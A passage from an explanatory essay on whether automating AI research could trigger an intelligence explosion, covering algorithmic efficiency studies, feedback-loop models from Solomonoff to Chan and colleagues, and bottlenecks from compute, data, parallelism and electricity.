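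Comparing models of different sizes revealed most of the missing improvement. Before 2017, leading language models often used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The transformer replaced it. A transformer can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, so it makes good use of chips that perform many operations in parallel. Its advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

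The other large gain came from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this made training 3.7 times more efficient at 2023 budgets, and that inventions whose benefits do not depend on scale added a factor of about 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the two changes whose benefits grow with compute, including 72 percent from the transformer alone. Allen and Greaves were right that major breakthroughs come irregularly, although the transformer did not require a theory of cognition.

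One invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose an old method and a new one make equal errors at a starting level of compute. As compute grows, the old method's error falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, and the new method's falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.06.

| Compute used | Error, old method | Error, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new | Efficiency gain |
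|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 time |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1 million | 10 times |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 0.25 | 1 trillion | 100 times |

Nobody invents anything between the first row and the last, but the measured gain from software rises a hundredfold because developers use more compute.

This makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and software. In the example, switching to the new method before compute grows changes nothing, so all the improvement seems to come from compute. If the switch comes after compute grows, software gets credit for a hundredfold gain, even though the total improvement is the same. To account for this, Ho and colleagues (2024) averaged each factor's contribution over the possible orders. They attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to greater compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

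Measured growth in efficiency also depends on the starting point used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same additional improvement. Their efficiency grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary transformers because it is always twice as high.

The common claim that AI software improves much faster than hardware may be true only for developers with large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for very small training runs may have improved only 20-fold over the period, compared with 32-fold for hardware over ten years of Moore's law.

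These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models. When Gundlach and colleagues allowed for a 25 percent error in the measured difference between the LSTM and transformer trends, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they ran no experiments of their own on data, and the study stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent progress from reinforcement learning. Ho points out that AI abilities improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

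### What is left of the objection

Hardware alone is not enough. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer using an LSTM would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match the best training methods of 2023. Getting that much more compute for the same price would take almost sixteen years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, or 35 years at one doubling every three years.

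But the need for software is no longer a good reason to think that machine intelligence must wait until scientists understand the mind. Developers can obtain much of the software through training, and more compute helps them do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows sixfold in the same period, effective compute grows about thirtyfold, with compute and efficiency contributing almost equally.

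A sceptic can still argue that the next improvement as large as the transformer requires a new idea, and that hardware trends can't predict when someone will have it. The scale-dependence finding is also a reason for caution, because some of the measured progress in software would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. If that growth stopped, software might also improve more slowly, even with the same number of researchers.

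## The mathematics of machines improving machines

If AI systems did the research that improves AI software, each improvement would make the research workforce faster or larger, so it could find the next improvement sooner. Researchers have modelled this feedback since at least 1985. Their results range from runaway growth to gains that soon fade, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much harder each new improvement is to find.

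### Infinite speed in four years

Suppose that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the work of making computers faster, and that they need two years to double the speed. They then run on the faster computers, so they work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The doublings after that take six months, three months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, so after four years there have been infinitely many doublings.

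Ord and Chalmers both trace this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) used slower figures and a more careful model. He assumed that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, and that the pace would rise in proportion to the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. The number of machines depended on spending. If the yearly budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half.

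Solomonoff guessed that machines equal to 10,000 computer scientists would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. From then on, spending $10 million a year would bring the infinity in 11 years, provided that someone had written the software. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and expected the scientific community to become at least 100 times larger instead.

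Moravec later found that speed does not have to double with each generation to become infinite in a finite time. Suppose again that the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the waits are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. Their total grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the waits are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 and so on, and they add up to less than 3.3 years.

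These models all assume that each step takes no more research than the last. If later steps take more, the extra speed may only make up for the extra work.

### Whether better designers make proportionately better designs

Chalmers sets out the general argument in three steps. People will build AI as intelligent as an average person, probably within centuries. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person. Within further decades, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows that disasters or deliberate decisions to stop could prevent this.

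The second step requires a method that developers can keep improving. Machine learning is probably such a method, but copying a brain is not, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. The thesis therefore does not have to hold forever, and Chalmers suggests limiting it to perhaps a hundred generations.

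He also saw how it could fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then raise intelligence by only about 21 percent. Walsh makes the same point with a simpler series. If the first generation adds half the original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the system never exceeds twice its starting level.

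Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which eventually exceeds any number. This is correct, but the series grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10^43 terms to pass 100. At one improvement a day, passing 10 would take 34 years, and passing 100 would take far longer than the age of the universe. Diminishing returns therefore do not have to impose a ceiling, but they can make growth too slow to call an explosion.

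The AI researcher Drew McDermott also objected that shrinking steps may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument counts only steps of at least a fixed size. That makes the logic valid but leaves open whether designers can keep taking such steps. Chalmers agreed that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on this. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody has seen one, perhaps because a slightly better teacher does not produce proportionately better teachers, or because pupils' brains have limits. AI design may be different, but settling that requires evidence about AI design itself.

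Walsh supports his distinction between skill at a task and skill at self-improvement with the history of neural networks. They became much better at recognizing speech, but that did not help them improve their own learning methods, which people had to improve for them. People also find it easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning in general.

Yampolskiy answers that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. He concedes that the objection is probably the strongest one to an intelligence explosion, since nobody knows whether such a system could keep raising its own intelligence. The objection has lost some force since 2016, because AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Chalmers can also restate his argument without mentioning intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps its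 owner build systems with more of it, though how much more remains in doubt.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers relies mainly on the example of Turing. He thinks Turing's design ability was only slightly above average, yet Turing helped create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing important. Thorstad objects that one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, cannot show what will happen after many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the thesis with little support, but they do not show that it is false.

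Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt claims of sustained accelerating growth. Such claims are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. Physical limits and resource shortages eventually slow any technology. Finally, he argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites Thompson and colleagues' chess data, but these are weaker evidence because Elo ratings are logarithmic.

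He has better evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to put in far more effort to keep Moore's law going.

The chip figure undermines a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In the model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed per unit of improvement. Bostrom gets singular growth by assuming that a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. He justifies the assumption by supposing that computing capacity had been doubling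 every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant.

### The feedback equation

Progress can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the research staff grows fast enough to compensate. Economists who study innovation use an equation to compare these two effects. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues applied it to AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed. Leading researchers take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, although some of them work for companies with a financial interest in it.

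In the equation, A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour and t is time. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the percentage growth rate of software quality by 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Each doubling of quality divides the growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve by 2^β. Together they give

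dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. With a fixed staff, E stays the same while A rises, so the growth rate falls if β is above zero.

Full automation changes this because the research staff is itself software. Suppose A measures how efficiently that software runs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting kA for E gives

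dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β),

where c is k^λ. The growth rate is now c·A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress fades.

Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β, while Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both numbers are above 1 when λ is greater than β and below 1 when λ is less than β, but their values can differ widely. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2 by Chan and colleagues' definition and 1.3 by Ord's. The published estimates that Chan and colleagues use are for λ/β.

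When progress is steady, the ratio r is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. This makes Thorstad's figures for computer chips look less discouraging. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That puts r at about 5. It would be lower for researchers alone, because the effort figure includes spending on equipment. Even so, ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

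Bostrom's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Solomonoff made the same two assumptions about research.

The meaning of A is the weakest part of the derivation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to combine greater efficiency and greater ability in a single number. If better software produces more capable researchers instead of more of them, the equation holds only on the questionable assumption that twice the quality is worth twice the staff. Ord says a model of efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since efficiency gains add AI researchers without making any of them smarter. He considers such a model something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

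### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three areas of AI research in their worked example, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Doubling the research staff then multiplies the pace by about 2.6, while doubling software quality roughly halves it. Once research is fully automated, doubling software quality also doubles the effective research staff, so the net effect is to multiply the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76 percent as long as the last.

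The first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate for training efficiency.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Software quality at the end | Pace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 times |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 times |
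| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would originally have taken a year takes about five weeks. If the pattern continued, the model would reach infinity after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect that, because some problems require steps in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also say that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

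The example may assume too slow a start. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies now employ thousands. An increase that large could speed up progress immediately, unless there was too little compute for experiments.

On the other hand, a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. According to Ord, the growth theory behind the equation assumes that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. But λ and β come from the same data, so a lower λ might go with a lower β. Machines might also cooperate better than people do. Solomonoff thought that making one machine n times larger would multiply its scientific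 output by much more than n, because its parts could share ideas far more fully than people can by talking.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90 percent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. If the model is right, each interval has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

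The next table shows how much r matters when β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings make the software 512 times better.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 1.54 times | 34 years |
| 0.73 | 1.21 times | 8 years |
| 1.00 | the same | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 17 months |
| 2.09 | 0.46 times | 8 months |
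| 3.21 | 0.21 times | 6 months |

The data are therefore compatible with both an abrupt explosion and a slowdown lasting decades. But even an r slightly below 1 would allow a great deal of progress. At an r of 0.73, software would become 512 times better in eight years, although each doubling would take longer than the one before.

The estimates may also be biased, and Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true r could be lower or higher:

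- Compute grew rapidly in the years that the data cover, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger computers. This would make r too high. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale makes this a serious concern.
- Most estimates leave out improvements after pre-training, such as better post-training and better use of tools. This would make r too low.
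- More capable researchers may be worth more than the equation allows, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. This would also make r too low.
- Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each area. The count may include too many people or too few, and the resulting error in r could go either way.
- Existing estimates measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends more directly on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

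Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year. In the worked example, software first doubles in less than five months and then grows even faster, far outside the range of those tests. The bias from growing compute is especially troubling because compute would barely grow during a software-driven intelligence explosion.

### The time each round takes

Even if r were known exactly, the feedback equation would have another weakness. When the exponent on A is above 1, A always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from raising A to a fixed power. If dA/dt equals A·log(A) instead, the growth rate keeps rising but A is finite at every date. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil claimed. It could happen if AI researchers became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, because each could use some of the others' ideas.

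Such growth would require a rather special equation if feedback were continuous, but Ord argues that it is the normal case because feedback takes time. He compares self-improvement to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, which in AI may be months or years.

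If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round brings a finite gain, so the total gain by that date is finite, however quickly the gains grow. Ord proves that quality reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity.

Solomonoff's four-year example meets both conditions. Yampolskiy's harmonic series meets the second, but does not include how long the rounds take. Large gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total length is infinite, and quality stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A, where A is its current level. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, quality reaches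 infinity even if the nth round adds just 1/n. This takes about a hundred years, so singular growth is not always fast.

If an AI system's ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, its ability would still be finite after any number of months. Whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, depends on what happens later, including how short the rounds of improvement can become.

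Ord doubts that generation times can shrink to zero. AI systems can rewrite the software tools around them in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out soon unless the underlying model also improves. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Before it starts, human researchers improve AI exponentially. As AI systems take over more of the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time cannot fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. This sequence assumes that each round improves AI by about the same percentage. Progress never becomes infinite, but the fast exponential phase could still be drastic. At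 ten times the human pace, a decade of progress would take one year.

### Three-month training runs

Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. In their worked example, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months. Less than a year after the start, software quality would therefore be doubling in less time than developers now need to train a new model.

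If each round of improvement takes three months and each new model is twice as good as the last, progress settles at one doubling every three months, or 1.5 times the original pace of one every 4.5 months. Going faster requires a larger improvement in each round, and the required improvements soon become enormous. At ten times the original pace, quality would double every 0.45 months, or nearly seven times in three months, so each new model would have to be about 100 times as good as the one before.

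Waiting for training runs to finish would slow progress even if the gains could become that large. The feedback equation assumes that every small improvement helps the research immediately. Suppose instead that the AI researchers improve only when a training run ends, every three months, and that λ, β and the constant c stay the same. The nine doublings then take about 27 months instead of 17, and growth never reaches infinity.

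Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around the delay. Developers could keep improving the same model through post-training, or use more efficient training methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. Both would help, but developers cannot use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a training run and to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

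## Limits on an intelligence explosion: experiments, data and the physical world

The feedback equation has a single input, research labour. AI research also uses chips for experiments, data for training and people for tasks that machines cannot yet do. If any of these stays scarce while the number of AI researchers multiplies, progress may slow long before the equation predicts.

### Many researchers, few chips

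A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it by training a model. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. Automation then gives it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers but no more chips. The larger staff can choose the 100 experiments more carefully, write the code without errors and stop hopeless runs early. If that makes each experiment five times as informative, research goes five times as fast with a hundred times the staff, and another 10,000 researchers might add almost nothing.

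Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs raises its compute per employee by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute. They are complements when σ is below 1, and the available compute then limits research speed no matter how much labour is added.

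The table shows how many times faster research becomes in a laboratory whose compute never changes. It uses the economists' standard formula, with equal weight on both inputs.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
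| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds compute to the feedback equation in this way. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires λ to be larger than β, as before. If σ is below 1, research effort stops rising at the ceiling, so growth slows if ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion then requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

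They estimated σ using data on four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

In the second version of their model, Whitfill and Wu assume that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models, so they count experiments instead of raw compute, dividing each company's research compute by its training compute. These experiments become more expensive as the largest models grow, and their price rose faster than salaries. With this measure, the same data give a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would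 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates have opposite implications, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is doubtful because allowing for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

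The disagreement is about what happens when software becomes twice as efficient. A laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments of that kind and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, σ no longer matters. But if useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model, better software doesn't let the laboratory run more of them, because the largest model grows more capable too.

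Small experiments can be informative. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws let developers predict a large model's loss from much smaller models. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a laboratory that tested only tiny models might have underrated it. Epoch AI thinks the need to test such inventions at scale could make compute a bottleneck, but calls the evidence shaky.

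Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, because in that case the growing number of researchers could not have made up for the decline in experiments.

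It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, one estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about five times the present pace. Across the economy, published estimates imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research. In the factory data, labour per machine varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands or millions. The data also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

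Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, as the table shows, the exact value makes little difference while labour grows its first hundredfold but a large difference later. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), also from Forethought, considers a much smaller speed-up and gives a 60 percent chance of more than three years' progress in one year. It assumes that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. These are informed guesses, and better records of how companies divide their compute would be more useful than further guessing.

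### When the text runs out

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the public stock is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that, if trends continued, developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

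An earlier version of the study predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It was wrong for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

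Even large errors of this kind add little time. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, ten times as much text supports a hundred times as much training compute. If compute for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, developers would use up the extra text in less than three years. They could gain a similar amount of time by training ever larger models on the same text, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the benefit levels off after roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

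Elon Musk has claimed that developers have already used up all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects this. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens leaves out images, video, private messages and AI-generated text. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that companies will use private messages on a large scale, for legal reasons, but they expect developers to find a way around the shortage. Companies spend far less on data than on chips, so they could shift plenty of money to data.

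The most successful way so far is reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. This suits mathematics and programming. Chan and colleagues point out that it also suits much of AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. A shortage of text might therefore do little to stop AI systems from improving AI.

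An intelligence explosion could still produce systems that are much weaker in other fields than in mathematics and programming. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where feedback can be slow, noisy or expensive. Medicine has the same problem, so superhuman mathematicians and programmers might arrive well before a superhuman doctor. In economics, nobody can rerun last year with a different tax law to test a model's advice. In philosophy and literature, experts often disagree about which answer is better. Human examples can fill some of these gaps, but people may struggle to demonstrate better-than-human performance.

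### Work that resists automation

The feedback equation treats every improvement in AI as if it added more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work AI does per unit of compute. Running more copies of present systems does not help with tasks they cannot do.

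Benjamin Jones uses a similar division for research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the overall work. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits the overall speed-up. That limit rises as automation spreads, so the speed of automation matters as much as which tasks machines cannot do today.

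Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled when growth becomes explosive across several research fields that help one another. In a simple example, the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by the supply of computing hardware. If doubling the researchers leads to only 0.8 of a doubling in software efficiency, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress fades. But if the larger workforce also improves chip design and production enough to bring 0.3 of a doubling in hardware, the total is 1.1 doublings and each round is larger than the last, even though neither field could sustain an explosion by itself.

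Higher economic output also pays for more research, which can raise output further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that higher output can pay for more compute and data too, which would loosen the limits on both.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated and so is 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Within six years the model reaches a singularity, meaning that its equations give an infinite value. Tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result as long as they are automated fast enough. Ord's argument about generation times rules out such an infinity if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, so the six-year figure is best read as when the model stops applying. The simulation also starts with software research already fully automated, so it does not predict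 when that will happen.

Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because better software can be used in research immediately, while better chips need new equipment and factories. Chan and colleagues note that there are no good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

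### A million researchers at once

Even a laboratory with unlimited chips and fully automated research might not be able to use all its researchers. In the feedback equation, doubling the research staff always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether the staff grows from ten to twenty or from a billion to two billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again.

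Research has the same structure when each experiment depends on the result of the last. A project with ten yes-or-no decisions, each taking a day to test, takes ten days. A laboratory could instead try all 1,024 combinations on the first day, but it would need about a hundred times as much computing in total. Like Pinker's blind search, this approach soon becomes hopeless as the number of decisions grows. Trammell calculates that storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

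A large staff also has to avoid duplicating work. Copies of an AI system have some advantages, since they can share code and experimental records without years of education, and they will not leave to found a rival company. But they also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the physicist who argued with Einstein over the theory for decades.

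Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. One example is the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Trammell's conclusion depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual feedback equation still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
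- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Hardly anyone has measured how much more AI agents achieve when more of them work on a problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The experiment would be cheap compared with the training runs it could help to forecast. However, a problem with a clear score may be easier to divide among agents than research without one.

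### Kelly's charge of "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that believers in the singularity expect too much from thinking. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagined people recognizing a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He was arguing against a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins in a few more, orders some from laboratories, and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later.

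Kelly called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argued that nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers do not contain the necessary data. Like Pinker, he stressed that experiments take time, since a cell's metabolism proceeds at its own pace. A simulation can run fast, but researchers still have to check its results against the real system.

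*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, first questions how much science depends on new data. People have often been slow to use the knowledge they already had. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device of about 30 gears that tracked the sky, and nobody seems to have made anything as complex for some 1,400 years. The reply then lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, get more information from it, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. Robots already do some of this by testing large numbers of chemicals at once.

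The reply's other main example is the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all advanced or appeared within six years. The reply's subjective guess is that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war. The example supports both sides, because money and talent sped up work that involved a great deal of building and testing, but the results still took years despite the urgency of the war.

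Kelly is right about the two-day scenario. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, calculates that if AI does 40 percent of scientific work 90 times faster, science as a whole speeds up by only about 65 percent. But this does not support Kelly's further claim that his readers need not worry about a singularity in their lifetimes, because an AI that did fifty years of medical research in ten would still change the world, though not overnight.

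His argument is also weaker against a software-driven intelligence explosion, because most experiments in AI research are run on computers. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that superintelligence could arrive quickly, but that laboratories, supply chains and regulators would then delay its effects outside AI research. During that delay, the singularity would already have happened by Vinge's definition, which dates it from the arrival of superhuman minds, but would still be some way off by Kurzweil's, which includes the transformation of human lives.

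### Chips, electricity and the laws of physics

An intelligence explosion that needs more hardware depends on factories and power stations. Sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, but electricity supply may be harder to expand that fast. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputer doubled every year. At that rate, its needs would rise from 300 megawatts in March 2025 to about one gigawatt in December 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

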